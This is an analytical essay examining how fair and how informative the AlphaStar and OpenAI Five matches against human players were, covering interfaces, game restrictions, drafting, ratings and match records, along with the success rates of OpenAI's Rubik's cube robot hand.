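The October camera interface gave AlphaStar full access to only about one screen of the map at a time. The restriction was real but looser than a human's:

| | January AlphaStar | October AlphaStar | Human player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible enemy units that are off screen | Full attributes | Position, owner and whether the sighting is current | Dots on the overview map |
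| Selecting one's own units off screen | Any set | Any set | Mainly groups saved to a key beforehand |
| Placing a building off screen | Yes | No | No |
| Sending units to a point off screen | By coordinates | By coordinates, more accurately than a human | By clicking on the overview map |

The October agent was less accurate than a person within its camera view. It chose targets on a 256-by-256 grid that covered the whole map, with the same spacing on screen as off it. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, Vinyals estimated the agent's precision at about half the size of a medium unit.

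The agent still received numbers where a person sees pictures. These included details that people must remember or work out, such as an enemy unit's armour upgrades, the time until it can attack again, and the presence of units hidden behind others. TLO told Rock Paper Shotgun that AlphaStar might be able to detect an advantage of 32 units to 31, but considered such cases marginal because humans are good at judging who will win a fight.

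Vinyals also told the site that AlphaStar "can't do actions outside of its camera view", but the paper he co-wrote describes an agent that can select units anywhere and give some orders with targets outside the camera. He may have been simplifying for a general audience, but a reader of the interview would think the interface was more like a human player's than it was.

Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge these extra abilities but write that the agent does not seem to exploit them in practice. They attribute this to its training, which began with imitation and then penalised it for straying from what the imitation agent would do. That's plausible, since an agent that learned from people who rarely command off-screen units may seldom do so itself. But the evidence they cite is a statement from a professional player, who describes the agent's control as a whole and doesn't mention off-screen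 selection. The player adds that AlphaStar with a camera "doesn't always catch everything" when its opponent does several things at once. This is decent evidence that the camera limited the agent, but much weaker evidence that the agent ignored its remaining advantages. Vinyals and colleagues do not report how often it used them.

DeepMind did measure how much the camera weakened an agent trained only by imitation. Against Elite, the strongest of StarCraft's ordinary built-in opponents, the agent won 87% of its games with a camera and 96% without one, so the camera more than tripled its losses. Under the Elo rating model, the agent without a camera would win about 78% of games between the two, though a comparison through one shared opponent is crude. DeepMind got the same improvement, from 87% to 96% in Protoss against Protoss, by training its imitation agent further on winning replays from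 very strong players.

So a full view of the map helped an agent considerably before it had done any reinforcement learning. It may have helped less afterwards, since an agent can learn to manage its camera, and the near tie on the January leaderboard suggests this. It may also have helped more against people, who attack in several places on purpose, than against a built-in opponent. To find out, DeepMind would have had to run the full league training with and without the camera and put both agents on the public server.

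### OpenAI Five's 16,000 numbers

OpenAI Five had a similar advantage in Dota 2 and kept it in the matches against OG. Berner and colleagues report that each hero's copy of the network received about 16,000 values at every step, including the remaining health and attack strength of every unit in sight, and chose an action seven or eight times a second. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) points out that a human would have to click on the units one at a time to see this information.

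Berner and colleagues acknowledged that a human has to click around to see parts of the map and the effects acting on each hero, while the agent receives all of this information at once. They did not use screen images because they wanted to study strategic planning rather than visual processing, and because producing images for every training game would have multiplied the computation required. They did not believe these differences significantly biased the comparison with humans.

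They had no experiment to support that belief, but it has some merit. A Dota player controls one hero and can usually keep the camera near it, so moving the camera takes up less of the game than in StarCraft. A team fight also involves at most ten heroes, fewer than the dozens of units in each army in a StarCraft battle.

On the other hand, those ten heroes have many abilities and items, and a player must keep track of which are ready. The AI researcher Mike Cook, whose blog post Canaan and colleagues discuss, noticed that in 2018 the agents interrupted spells and combined powerful abilities in ways that looked impossible for people, even with a reaction delay of 200 ms. This may be partly because the agents had instant access to information and never had to search for it. An article on Motherboard compared them to a team with "programmable mice and telepathy". The five copies did share their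 observations, so all of them immediately had information about a threat to any one hero, though "telepathy" was an exaggeration. Human teammates have to look at the overview map or tell each other.

OpenAI could have tested its belief by hiding the values a player wouldn't have on screen and measuring how much weaker the agent became. The question remains more open for Dota than for StarCraft.

### Whether any match could be completely fair

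Canaan and colleagues reviewed these complaints, along with earlier ones about backgammon, chess and Go, and sorted them into seven dimensions of fairness. The third column below shows how those dimensions apply to the 2019 matches.

| Dimension | What it compares | In the 2019 matches |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What each side perceives | Lists of numbers against screens |
| Output | Available actions, and their speed and precision | Direct commands against mouse and keyboard |
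| Experience | Time spent on the game | Up to 200 years for a January AlphaStar agent and 45,000 for OpenAI Five |
| Knowledge | Information that others have compiled | Human replays for AlphaStar, almost nothing about AlphaStar for MaNa |
| Compute | Processing power | One desktop graphics processor for AlphaStar during a match, far more in training |
| Psychological | Fear, fatigue and other states that affect play | Only the humans could tire or panic |
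| Common sense | Knowledge from outside the game | Favoured the humans |

Their argument that complete fairness is out of reach goes roughly like this. Human sports regulate input and output, for example through weight classes and drug bans, and count most other advantages as skill. People praise a player who has studied harder or stays calmer, but may call a machine with the same strengths unfair. Removing these advantages from the machine leads to odd results. Making a program simulate panic would only make it play worse, which defeats the purpose of building a strong player. Requiring agents to play from pixels would delay research on strategy until computer vision was essentially solved, and a stricter critic could then demand a robot arm on a real keyboard.

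Giving the human extra help does not make the match fair either. A chess player could fairly ask for a spare board to try out moves, since the program in effect has one, and then for a table of openings. If the help keeps increasing, the human ends up relaying moves from the same program they are playing against. Canaan and colleagues conclude that only a machine essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human could give a completely fair match, and that success in any single game is not enough to infer human-level intelligence.

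Canaan and colleagues seem right about complete fairness. But this doesn't help much with AlphaStar, because its critics wanted it to use a screen and act more slowly, not to share human weaknesses such as panic. DeepMind went a long way towards meeting both demands. Canaan and colleagues themselves treat each dimension as a matter of degree, so one match can be fairer than another. Their conclusion about intelligence also doesn't really depend on fairness, since even a perfectly fair win would show only that an agent can win at StarCraft.

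### Fairness to the player and evidence about strategy

People wanted a fair match both to give the human player a fair contest and to provide evidence that the agent made better decisions. The same change often serves both aims, but not always.

MaNa could reasonably object on sporting grounds to AlphaStar's 200 years of practice, since no human can practise that much. But the practice doesn't count against DeepMind's claim that AlphaStar made superior decisions, because an agent that learned good judgement slowly still has it. It does matter to claims about how efficiently the agent learns. Superhuman speed and a full view of the map are more damaging to the claim about decisions because they let an agent with worse judgement win.

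A match can also be unfair to the agent. If DeepMind had given the agent half the actions a professional uses and a smaller screen, and it still won, hardly anyone could attribute the win to speed or sight. Such a test only needs limits clearly below human ones, so it avoids the difficulty of measuring human limits exactly. DeepMind had some reason to think its agents could still play well under tighter limits, as halving the October action cap had lowered their rating by only four points in games against other agents. It did not test the halved cap against people.

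However, deciding where to look is itself part of strategy. In the thesis on AlphaStar's interface, David Choi of DeepMind treats fairness as a proxy for whether researchers are working on the right problem. An interface that departs too far from the way people play may remove whatever made the game interesting to study. Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun that he wanted the agent to realise when it couldn't control a group of units perfectly, and to move them away until it could come back to them. An agent with a full view and fast control never faces that decision, so the raw interface removed some of the hardest choices from the game as well as making AlphaStar's choices easier to carry out.

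Haomiao Huang, whose essay Canaan and colleagues cite, took almost the opposite view. Because DeepMind wanted techniques for real-world problems, Huang thought it was good that the agent had found strategies that exploited its own strengths. That makes sense for a system that will manage a power grid, which nobody would want to limit to one screen. But this is an argument that the method is useful. The interface still matters a great deal to DeepMind's claim in January that AlphaStar had won through better decisions and not through its interface.

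### AlphaStar on the public server

The October evaluation is the best evidence of how well AlphaStar played once DeepMind had limited both its speed and what it could see. AlphaStar played on Battle.net, Blizzard's official online service, which matches players with similar ratings. Its opponents had all agreed in advance to possibly face it, as most players did, but its account was anonymous, so they didn't know which games were against it. AlphaStar wasn't told who its opponents were either.

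DeepMind tested the agents at three stages of training: after imitation only, after 27 days in the league, and after all 44 days. The final agents played 30 games with each race. They used four maps from a pool of seven because Blizzard had changed the pool a few weeks earlier and DeepMind chose not to retrain. Human players also choose at least four maps. The middle-stage agents played 60 games with each race but lost their anonymity after 50 games, and DeepMind halted that stage while their ratings were still rising. It spread the final-stage games over several accounts to keep the agents anonymous.

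The final AlphaStar agents reached 6,275 MMR as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg. All three ratings were in Grandmaster, the top league, and Vinyals and colleagues put them above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. Players who reviewed the published replays counted 25 wins in 30 games as Protoss and 18 in 30 with each of the other races.

This is a very strong result, but it is below the level of the best professionals. Scientific American reported that AlphaStar had beaten "all but the very best humans", and ranking above 99.8% of players could still leave up to 180 better ones on that server alone. To check its method, DeepMind calculated a rating for TLO from 200 recent games and got 6,334, higher than any of the three agents' ratings. In Blizzard's model, a player rated *r* beats a player rated *s* with probability of about Φ((*r* − *s*)/568),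 where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. AlphaStar would therefore be expected to beat TLO in about 46% of games as Protoss, 31% as Terran and 19% as Zerg.

These percentages are rough because, with only 30 games per race, each rating has a standard error of very roughly 130 to 160 points. The Protoss agent and TLO were therefore effectively level, but the gap between TLO and the Zerg agent is probably too large to be explained by chance. AlphaStar didn't need the speed or view it had in January to beat nearly everyone, but those advantages may well have made the difference between an agent of about TLO's standard and one that could beat MaNa 5–0.

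DeepMind advertised "professionally approved conditions", and Vinyals and colleagues write that a professional player approved the interface and limits. That player was TLO, DeepMind's consultant and co-author, so the approval came from someone involved in the design. No other professional signed the statement in the paper. In DeepMind's announcement, MaNa, whom the paper thanks for advice, spoke positively of the camera and the action caps but added that a professional could still spot some of the system's weaknesses.

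Two days after the paper came out, Blizzard opened BlizzCon 2019, its fan convention in California, where visitors could play AlphaStar. Digital Trends' *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google’s DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II* (2019) described the agent as nearly impossible to beat. Serral, the professional whom Pietikäinen had used as the benchmark for human speed, also played it there informally. The Battle.net ratings do not include the BlizzCon games, which Choi's thesis lists as a later, additional evaluation by DeepMind. Serral had apparently played AlphaStar before. Around the day before the convention, a poster in the forum thread *AlphaStar reaches GM in all three races* (2019) wrote that Serral had beaten its Terran agent in a game that someone had put on YouTube. A second-hand report of one game and casual play on Blizzard's computers at a convention are weak evidence of how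 the agent would have done in a prepared series against one of the world's best players.

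## How much of the game was played

Critics of AlphaStar mostly objected to things the agent could do and a person could not, while the bigger complaint about OpenAI Five was that parts of the game were unavailable to both sides. OpenAI trained its agent on a cut-down version of Dota 2 and had its human opponents play that version too, so the wins are evidence about the full game only to the extent that the two versions are similar. OpenAI restored much of the game between June 2018 and April 2019, and the agent's results during that period give some idea of which cuts mattered.

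### From five heroes to seventeen

When OpenAI Five began to beat amateur teams in June 2018, both sides had to play the same five heroes, which players call a mirror match. This removed the draft, in which the teams take turns choosing their heroes before the game. In *Elon Musk's OpenAI Dota Dreamteam Sounds Pretty Weak, Actually*, Paez compared heroes to the defenders, midfielders and attackers of a football team, and pointed out that people in a mirror match can't choose a team whose roles fit together.

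The June rules also barred wards and Roshan. Wards are items that let a team see parts of the map that fog of war would otherwise hide. Roshan is a powerful monster that usually takes a whole team to kill, and it drops an item that brings a dead hero back to life. Paez likened Dota without these things to tee-ball, a children's version of baseball. In its June announcement, OpenAI (2018) called wards and Roshan "central components of professional-level play" and acknowledged that the small set of heroes made the game "very different" from Dota at the top level, though less different from ordinary public games.

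| | June 2018 | Early August 2018 | April 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heroes available | 5 | 18 | 17 |
| Choice of heroes | None (mirror match) | Draft | Draft |
| Wards, Roshan, invisibility | Barred | Allowed | Allowed |
| Couriers per team | 5, invulnerable | 5, invulnerable | 1, which enemies can kill |
| Bottle and Divine Rapier (two items) | Barred | Barred | Allowed |
| Illusions and summoned units | Barred | Barred | Barred |

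OpenAI restored wards, Roshan and invisibility in about a month. It wrote that many commenters had thought this would take another year. But an agent can have access to part of a game without playing that part well. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* reported that in the August match the agent often put wards in useless places and let invisible opponents get away. OpenAI had already fixed one cause of the poor warding by splitting the network output that chose both where a hero walked and where it placed a ward. With a single output, heroes had tended to drop wards in whatever direction they were going. Later that month, The Register's *OpenAI bots smashed in their first clash against human Dota 2 pros* described the agent's heroes lingering outside Roshan's lair.

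Berner and colleagues list only two limits that remained on the game by the match against OG in April 2019. The first was that the agent supported 17 of the 117 heroes. OpenAI had dropped an 18th, Lich, because a game update changed its abilities so much. The second was that the rules excluded four things that let a player control several units at once (the Illusion Rune, Helm of the Dominator, Manta Style and Necronomicon). Upcomer's *OpenAI Five defeat Dota 2 champions OG in showmatch* reported that Divine Rapier and Bottle were also barred, but OpenAI's log of changes shows that the agent gained Bottle in October 2018 and Divine Rapier in November.

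### What hand-written code decided

Even in the games against OG, hand-written code made some decisions instead of the network. It bought items and improved abilities on a fixed schedule for each hero, chose which items to keep ready for use and which to store, and set where the courier went. It also kept heroes stocked with healing items and other consumables until a certain point in the game.

In training, OpenAI randomly removed items from the shopping lists and added others that people often buy for the same hero, so that the network would meet opponents with different equipment. In a real match the list stayed the same whatever the opponents did. A human team that sees an enemy hero becoming dangerous can buy something to counter it, but OpenAI Five couldn't. The scripts therefore limited how well the agent could play, but they also meant it didn't have to learn a large part of Dota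 strategy. The item lists drew on human expertise, and Berner and colleagues thank the writer of a set of Dota guides for them.

OpenAI became less keen to remove the scripts once it was winning. After the losses of August 2018, it wrote that it needed to remove the last pieces of scripted logic. Berner and colleagues still believed that the agent could ultimately play better without the scripts, but saw no reason to remove them because the agent had already reached superhuman performance. That was a reasonable engineering decision, but it leaves open whether reinforcement learning would have found good item choices by itself.

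OpenAI did move one decision from the script to the network: when to use a buyback, which lets a player whose hero has died spend gold to bring it back at once. At first the network used buybacks less well than the script had, and the agent began to change its whole strategy to suit games in which everyone misused them. OpenAI then gradually raised the share of training games in which the network controlled buybacks, and the network had full control by mid-December 2018. Four months later, the agent's early buybacks were one of the things that surprised OG. Irpan, a machine-learning researcher who blogged about the match, suggested that human players might learn from them, though he doubted whether they made sense. If the network found something new by controlling buybacks, it might also have done so if it had chosen items too.

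### The couriers and the match record

A courier carries items from the shop to the heroes. In the normal game of the time, each team shared one courier, and enemies could kill it. Until August 2018, OpenAI's version gave every hero its own invulnerable courier. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), these couriers led to the agent's characteristic high-pressure style. They kept bringing healing items to the front, so its heroes could keep attacking when players in a normal game would have had to retreat.

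MoonMeander, one of the five strong players who faced the agent on 5 August, recalled being about to kill a hero when a courier arrived at "the frame-perfect moment" with a healing item, which the hero used instantly. Hand-written code had made the delivery, so the network had learned at most half of the feat. An anonymous commenter on Dotabuff, a Dota statistics site, complained that the couriers had changed the pace of the game and let the bots overpower people by constantly healing. OpenAI acknowledged that to many observers the games hadn't felt like "Real Dota". The human team had couriers too, but its players had spent years learning when to retreat, while OpenAI Five had trained only on a version of the game in which it seldom needed to.

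OpenAI switched to a single, killable courier less than a week before The International, where the agent lost both its games. OpenAI said that it didn't believe the switch had caused the losses and that the agent needed more training and fewer bugs. OpenAI offered no experiment to support this, but the match record that Berner and colleagues published helps to check the claim.

| Date | Opponent | Agent's wins–losses | Conditions |
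|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2018 | OpenAI staff and audience teams | 4–0 | Mirror match, several couriers, no invisibility |
| 5 August 2018 | Team of commentators, mostly former professionals | 2–1 | Several couriers; the agent drafted in its wins, the audience drafted for it in its loss |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 | Drafted, several couriers |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming; a team of Chinese stars | 0–2 | Line-ups set in advance, one courier |
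| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 | Two games with set line-ups, one drafted |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 | One game with a set line-up, one drafted, two mirror matches |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 | Two games drafted, one "reverse drafted" |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2–0 | Drafted |

The record mostly supports OpenAI. Team Secret, then ranked fourth on the professional circuit, beat the agent when it still had all its couriers, so the extra couriers weren't enough to beat a top team. From October onwards the agent won all 12 listed games with a single courier, so by then it didn't need the extra ones. They may well have decided the games against the commentators, whom the agent beat in under 25 minutes each time it drafted its own heroes.

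The lengths of the games suggest that the agent's play had changed too. In August 2018 its three wins each took 25 minutes or less, and its five losses each took more than 35. Berner and colleagues describe an early style that relied on large group fights and had no way to recover after falling behind. In October the agent beat Team Lithium in two games of about 48 minutes each. Pressure and quick healing might explain the August wins, but they can't explain these longer ones in the same way.

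The list covers only what Berner and colleagues call major matches. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, tweeted on 21 August 2018 that the agent had lost to several non-professional teams the week before, and none of those games are on the list. The run of 12 wins therefore covers only selected matches, though the opponents included four professional teams. Irpan noted that OG was only 11th in one world ranking by April 2019, but thought this hardly mattered because the agent had also beaten other professional teams.

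### What 4.9 million match-ups meant for the draft

The remaining large restriction was the pool of heroes. There are 6,188 ways to choose five heroes from 17 for one team, and 792 ways to choose five of the remaining 12 for the other. Multiplying these gives 4,900,896 possible match-ups. With all 117 heroes, the same calculation gives 167,549,733 × 134,153,712, or about 2.2 × 10^16, which is more than four billion times as many. (Irpan's figure for 17 heroes is twice as high, apparently because it counts the swapping of sides a second time.)

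OpenAI took advantage of the small number of heroes to automate the draft. The network had an extra output that estimated the agent's chance of winning from the current state of the game. On the first frame, games differ almost only in which heroes are on each team, so the estimate for that frame serves as a rating of the match-up. OpenAI computed it for every possible match-up in advance. A drafting program then used minimax to choose heroes. It worked backwards from the last pick, assuming that each team would always choose the hero that was best for it, to find the pick that left the agent best off against the strongest reply. In August 2018, with 18 heroes and 11 million match-ups, OpenAI built the whole drafting system in a week (OpenAI, 2018).

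OpenAI Five drafted heroes using a table of every possible match-up, which would not have worked for the full game. At a million match-ups a second, a computer would finish the table for 17 heroes in five seconds and the table for 117 in about 700 years. Professionals who draft from the whole pool have to judge combinations that nobody has ever tried, while OpenAI Five could look up any match-up in its table.

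In August the program correctly predicted the winner of all three games against the commentators. It gave the agent a 95% chance of winning the first, although human observers thought the line-ups were about even, and a 76% chance of winning the second. The agent won both. For the third game, the audience chose the agent's heroes and deliberately picked badly. The program gave the agent a 2.9% chance, and it lost after 36 minutes. Fogged, one of the human players, put his own team's chances at about 5% whenever the bots drafted. This supports the critics who said the agent was winning on drafts it knew better than anyone.

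The estimates were biased, though, because they came from games that the agent played against itself. They measured how well two line-ups would do if OpenAI Five controlled both. The program rated the hero Earthshaker low, partly because the agent had trouble with the geometry of Fissure, an ability that blocks paths. In August a human player had used a Fissure to trap one of the agent's heroes, which just stood there. A hero that OpenAI Five plays badly may be an excellent choice for a human opponent.

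Later results also depended less on the draft. Of the 12 wins from October onwards, six came without the usual draft: three with line-ups set in advance, two in mirror matches, and one in the "reverse drafted" game, in which the teams probably swapped the line-ups they had chosen. The agent could beat professionals without the table, but it is less certain that it could have beaten OG that way, because it drafted in both games against them.

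Except in the draft, the jump from 4.9 million to 2.2 × 10^16 greatly overstates how much harder the full game is, because the count grows very fast with the number of heroes. Dropping Lich alone cut it from 11 million to 4.9 million, although one hero clearly did not account for more than half the game's difficulty. The full game has about seven times as many heroes to learn and about 50 times as many pairs of heroes who may help or hinder each other (6,786 against 136). Those figures are probably closer to the real increase in difficulty.

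Players also don't learn match-ups one by one. OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of training come to roughly 500 million games of 45 minutes, or about 100 for each match-up possible with 17 heroes if it had met them all equally often. A professional who has played 10,000 games can have met at most one in 500 of those match-ups, but plays unfamiliar ones well by knowing what each hero does and how heroes combine. A network that learns in a similar way wouldn't need billions of times more practice for the full pool. The full game would still be harder in a way that the number of match-ups doesn't reflect, because a few of the missing heroes depend on controlling several units at once, which OpenAI Five had no way of doing.

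### Attempts to enlarge the pool

OpenAI saw "very little slowdown" in training when it went from five heroes to 18, and expected the same from adding more. After The International it spent several weeks training with pools of up to 25 heroes. The new heroes reached about the 95th percentile of human players and were still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level before the match with OG, so OpenAI went back to the smaller pool. It suggested that the network might be too small, that training might need better matchmaking, or that the new heroes might need more time to catch up with the ones the agent had already mastered. OpenAI believed the problem was solvable but had not had time to find out which explanation was right.

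Berner and colleagues later tested the size of the pool more systematically. They trained agents from scratch with different numbers of heroes, drew the teams at random from each pool, and compared how quickly the agents improved early in training. With 80 heroes, an agent learned at about 0.8 times the speed of one with 17. From this they hypothesised that an agent with the larger pool could reach a similar level to OpenAI Five with about 20% more training. (Taken literally, a speed of 0.8 means 25% more.)

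This result is encouraging but narrower than it appears. To compare the agents fairly, Berner and colleagues tested them all in games that used only five heroes, so the result shows how much the extra heroes slowed the agent's learning of those five, but not how well it played the other 75. They also warn that the slowdown could get worse later in training.

Still, with 80 heroes in the pool, each of the five test heroes appeared about a fifth as often as with 17, yet the agent learned to play them only a little more slowly. Much of what it learned from other heroes must have carried over. That makes sense early in training, when an agent is learning what every hero has to do, such as walking to the right places, collecting gold and joining fights. Skills specific to each hero matter more at professional level, which may be why the new heroes in the 25-hero trial lagged. But OpenAI had added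 those heroes to an agent already very good at the others, and it didn't train an agent from scratch on a large pool all the way to professional level, so neither experiment settles the question.

Researchers at the Chinese company Tencent went further in Honor of Kings, a game of the same genre in which two teams of five heroes also fight over a map. In *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), they describe OpenAI's trial as "unacceptably slow training and degraded AI performance". That is harsher than OpenAI's own account, in which the new heroes were still improving, and the Tencent researchers had a method of their own to recommend. But they also report that their own training broke down when they mixed heroes at random from the start. Their remedy was to teach the agent in stages:

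1. They divided 40 heroes into four groups of ten and trained a separate, smaller network on each group, always with the same two teams.
2. They trained one larger network to copy the choices of all four.
3. They let that network go on learning in games with teams drawn at random from all 40 heroes.

Forty heroes allow about 214 billion match-ups, too many for OpenAI's lookup table. The Tencent researchers instead built a drafting program that searches only the promising picks and uses a network to judge them. Their agent won 40 of 42 matches against professionals. This is good evidence that OpenAI was right to call the problem solvable and that a learned draft can replace the lookup table, but the Tencent agent played a different game, with about a third as many heroes as Dota.

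### AlphaStar's single match-up

In January 2019, DeepMind wrote that AlphaStar "plays the full game of StarCraft II", unlike earlier programs, which had relied on restricted rules or simplified maps. The agents that beat TLO and MaNa had trained for and played only one of the six possible pairings of StarCraft's three races, Protoss against Protoss, on one map, Catalyst LE. Professionals have to know several maps.

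DeepMind's phrase "without any game restrictions" was accurate about play within a game. Catalyst was a standard competitive map, and the rules barred no Protoss unit or building, whereas every match OpenAI played had restrictions within the game. But DeepMind had restricted which games were played, and a reader who saw only the headline claim would think the agent could play any race against any other. DeepMind explained that using one race reduced training time and made results in its internal league less variable, and said the same method could be applied to any race. The October agents, which played all three races, later confirmed this. DeepMind used the phrase again that month, when it was much closer to the truth.

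In their paper on the October agents, Vinyals and colleagues listed four ways in which OpenAI Five's task had been easier than AlphaStar's: some of the rules were simplified, players could choose only some of the heroes, hard-coded systems handled parts of the game, and the agents didn't have to look through a camera. All four are accurate, and Berner and colleagues disclose them too. But the difference in hard-coding is smaller than it looks. OpenAI wrote human knowledge about what to buy into a script, but Berner and colleagues point out that AlphaStar also got help with similar decisions, such as the order in which to construct buildings, because DeepMind trained it with statistics from human games.

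### A smaller game or a different one

Some restrictions keep the same kind of problem but give the player fewer cases to learn, while others change which skill wins. One way to tell them apart is to try the strategy that works in the restricted game in the full one. If it still works, or would after more practice of the same kind, the restriction only made the task smaller, and a win under it is real but incomplete evidence of ability at the full game. Otherwise, the win is evidence of some other ability.

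Restricting AlphaStar's matches to one map and to Protoss against Protoss mostly made the task smaller, at least against MaNa, who plays that pairing all the time. For TLO, a Zerg specialist, the same restriction removed the skill that had made him a top professional. OpenAI Five's invulnerable couriers clearly changed which skill won, because constant attack was a good plan only while healing kept arriving, and players no longer had to decide when to retreat. OpenAI needed months of further training without invulnerable couriers before its system regularly beat professionals.

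OpenAI Five's skills in fighting, collecting gold and attacking together should carry over to other heroes with more training, as the experiments with larger hero pools suggest. Its drafting method does not carry over, because it relied on a pool small enough for a computer to search every possible draft and store the results in a lookup table, which avoided a hard judgement. Irpan also regretted the small pool because strategies that are good among 17 heroes may not be good among 117, so people could learn less from watching the agent.

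The ban on illusions is the hardest restriction to judge. Illusions are copies of a hero that a player can use to deceive opponents. Merlini, who played in the August match, thought the ban had helped the agent because it never had to guess which hero was real. The players had assumed this was why OpenAI banned illusions, but they later learned that OpenAI was worried the agent would control many units at once more precisely than any human could. Berner and colleagues give a third reason, that letting the agent control several units would have added technical complexity. All of these may be true. OpenAI never lifted the ban, so nobody found out whether illusions would have exposed a weakness in the agent or given it the same kind of advantage that AlphaStar had with its Stalkers.

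A restriction can also make a win better evidence of strategy, as DeepMind's tighter cap on AlphaStar's actions seems to have done. TLO told Rock Paper Shotgun that AlphaStar's play before the tighter cap had been "a little bit degenerate", often favouring a single unit and one perfectly executed attack. He said it explored a wider range of strategies very soon after DeepMind imposed the cap.

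## What the robot hand learned, and how often it succeeded

Like OpenAI Five with its scripted item purchases, OpenAI's robot hand combined learning with hand-written code, which worked out the moves. Most of the public argument was about whether that counts as solving a Rubik's cube. How often the hand succeeded matters more, and OpenAI's figures for this are easy to misread.

### From a scrambled cube to finger movements

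The hand itself was not new. OpenAI used the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a commercial five-fingered model that had been around for some 15 years, and mounted it in a cage with three cameras and a motion-capture system that tracks lights on the fingertips. A solve works like this:

1. The Kociemba solver takes the scrambled position and returns a list of face turns that solves it.
2. The system breaks the list into subgoals, each a flip or a quarter-turn of the top face. OpenAI found the top face far easier to turn than the others, so the hand turns a side face by first flipping it to the top.
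3. The cameras and sensors report where the fingertips are, how the cube is lying, and the angle of each of its six faces.
4. About 12 times a second, a control network compares these readings with the current subgoal and chooses a movement for each of the hand's 20 powered joints. When the hand reaches the subgoal, the network gets the next one.

The control network never receives the whole plan. Its subgoals in training were random flips and quarter-turns, so it learned to carry out these moves but not which ones bring a cube closer to its solution.

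The face angles are the hardest thing to measure, because the fingers and palm hide much of the cube and the centre sticker of an ordinary face looks the same after a quarter-turn. The angles matter because a face that is too far out of line locks the faces next to it. OpenAI tried two solutions. The first was a modified Giiker cube, a Rubik's cube with built-in sensors and a Bluetooth transmitter, sold by the Chinese company Xiaomi. The original measures angles only in steps of 90 degrees, so OpenAI replaced its insides to measure them to within about 5 degrees. The second solution used only cameras. OpenAI cut a corner out of each centre sticker on a normal cube to make quarter-turns visible, and trained a vision network to read the angles.

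The cameras supplied the cube's position and orientation in both cases, but they were much less accurate than the sensors for the face angles. On real images, OpenAI's best vision network was off by about 14 degrees on average for the angle of the top face, while the modified Giiker cube was off by about 6.

### Training with ever more varied simulations

In training, the control network received a reward for moving the cube closer to the subgoal, a bonus of 5 for reaching it, and a penalty of 20 for dropping the cube. It accumulated roughly 13,000 years of simulated practice over several months, using 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines.

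In ordinary domain randomization, somebody has to decide how widely to vary the simulation. If the variation is too small, the network fails on the real robot, and if it is too large, the network struggles to learn. OpenAI's main technical contribution was automatic domain randomization, which increases the variation as the network improves.

Each property of the simulation, such as the size of the cube, has a lower and an upper limit. Both limits start at the same value, based on measurements of the real robot, so there is no variation at first. The training software then repeatedly picks one property, sets it to one of its limits, draws all the others at random from their current ranges, and counts how many subgoals the network reaches in a row. Once it has 240 results for a limit, it moves that limit outwards a little if the average is 20 or more, and back in if the average is 10 or less.

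By the end of training, the simulated cube measured from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres across and weighed between 36 and 158 grams. Gravity varied between 6 and 14 metres per second squared (the real value is about 9.8). OpenAI measured the overall variety by the average logarithm of the widths of all the ranges. This was 0.479 for the best network and at most −0.569 for ranges chosen by hand. The difference of 1.048 means that a typical range was nearly three times (e^1.048) as wide as one chosen by hand.

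OpenAI tested the technique most carefully on an easier task, in which the hand turns a solid block to one requested orientation after another, up to 50 in a row. On the real robot, a network trained with hand-chosen ranges averaged 2.7 reorientations. A network trained with automatic ranges averaged 13.3 after the same amount of training on the same hardware, and one trained for much longer averaged 32. Each average comes from only ten trials, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be luck.

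The same experiment suggests that these numbers are sensitive to changes in equipment. OpenAI reran the network behind its 2018 block-turning result on the 2019 equipment, and its average fell from 18.8 reorientations to 4.0. OpenAI had modified the hand and the rest of the apparatus in the meantime.

OpenAI also thinks the control network learned to adapt while it works. The network has a memory that carries over from one moment to the next, and in 10,000 simulated trials its first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which took about four seconds. When researchers wiped the memory partway through, the network slowed down and then recovered. They also trained a small separate network to tell from this memory, with over 80% accuracy, whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. This is fairly good evidence that the control network works out some properties of the cube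 it is holding. OpenAI called this "learning to learn", though in the paper it defined the term narrowly, as learning how the robot and cube behave.

OpenAI tested the real robot hand with a rubber glove on, with fingers tied, with a blanket over it, and while poking it with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand could still complete several flips and turns under each condition. OpenAI didn't count successes and failures in these tests, so they show that the network tolerates disturbances but not how well.

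### Ten trials for each system

For the main test, OpenAI started each trial from a solved cube and had the hand scramble it. OpenAI drew one scramble at random with the software that official speed-solving competitions use, and used it for every network in every trial. The scramble takes 26 quarter-turns and 17 flips, for a total of 43 steps. If the hand finished the scramble, it began undoing it, until it had completed 50 steps in total. A trial ended early if the hand dropped the cube or spent 128 seconds on one step.

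| Training | Face angles from | Steps completed, mean | Steps completed, median | Half the scramble | Whole scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges, two weeks | Sensor cube | 1.8 | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensor cube | 3.8 | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, months | Sensor cube | 17.8 | 12.5 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic ranges, months (best network) | Sensor cube | 26.8 | 22 | 60% | 20% |
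| Automatic ranges, months (best network) | Cameras | 12.8 | 10.5 | 20% | 0% |

Every percentage in the table comes from ten trials, so 20% means two.

OpenAI treats scrambling a solved cube as equivalent to solving a scrambled one. This is right for the fingers, since the control network gets the same sort of instructions either way and the steps are equally hard in both directions. Starting with a solved cube also meant that staff didn't have to set up a scrambled one correctly before each trial. The one small exception OpenAI mentions is that a solved cube is slightly easier for the cameras to track.

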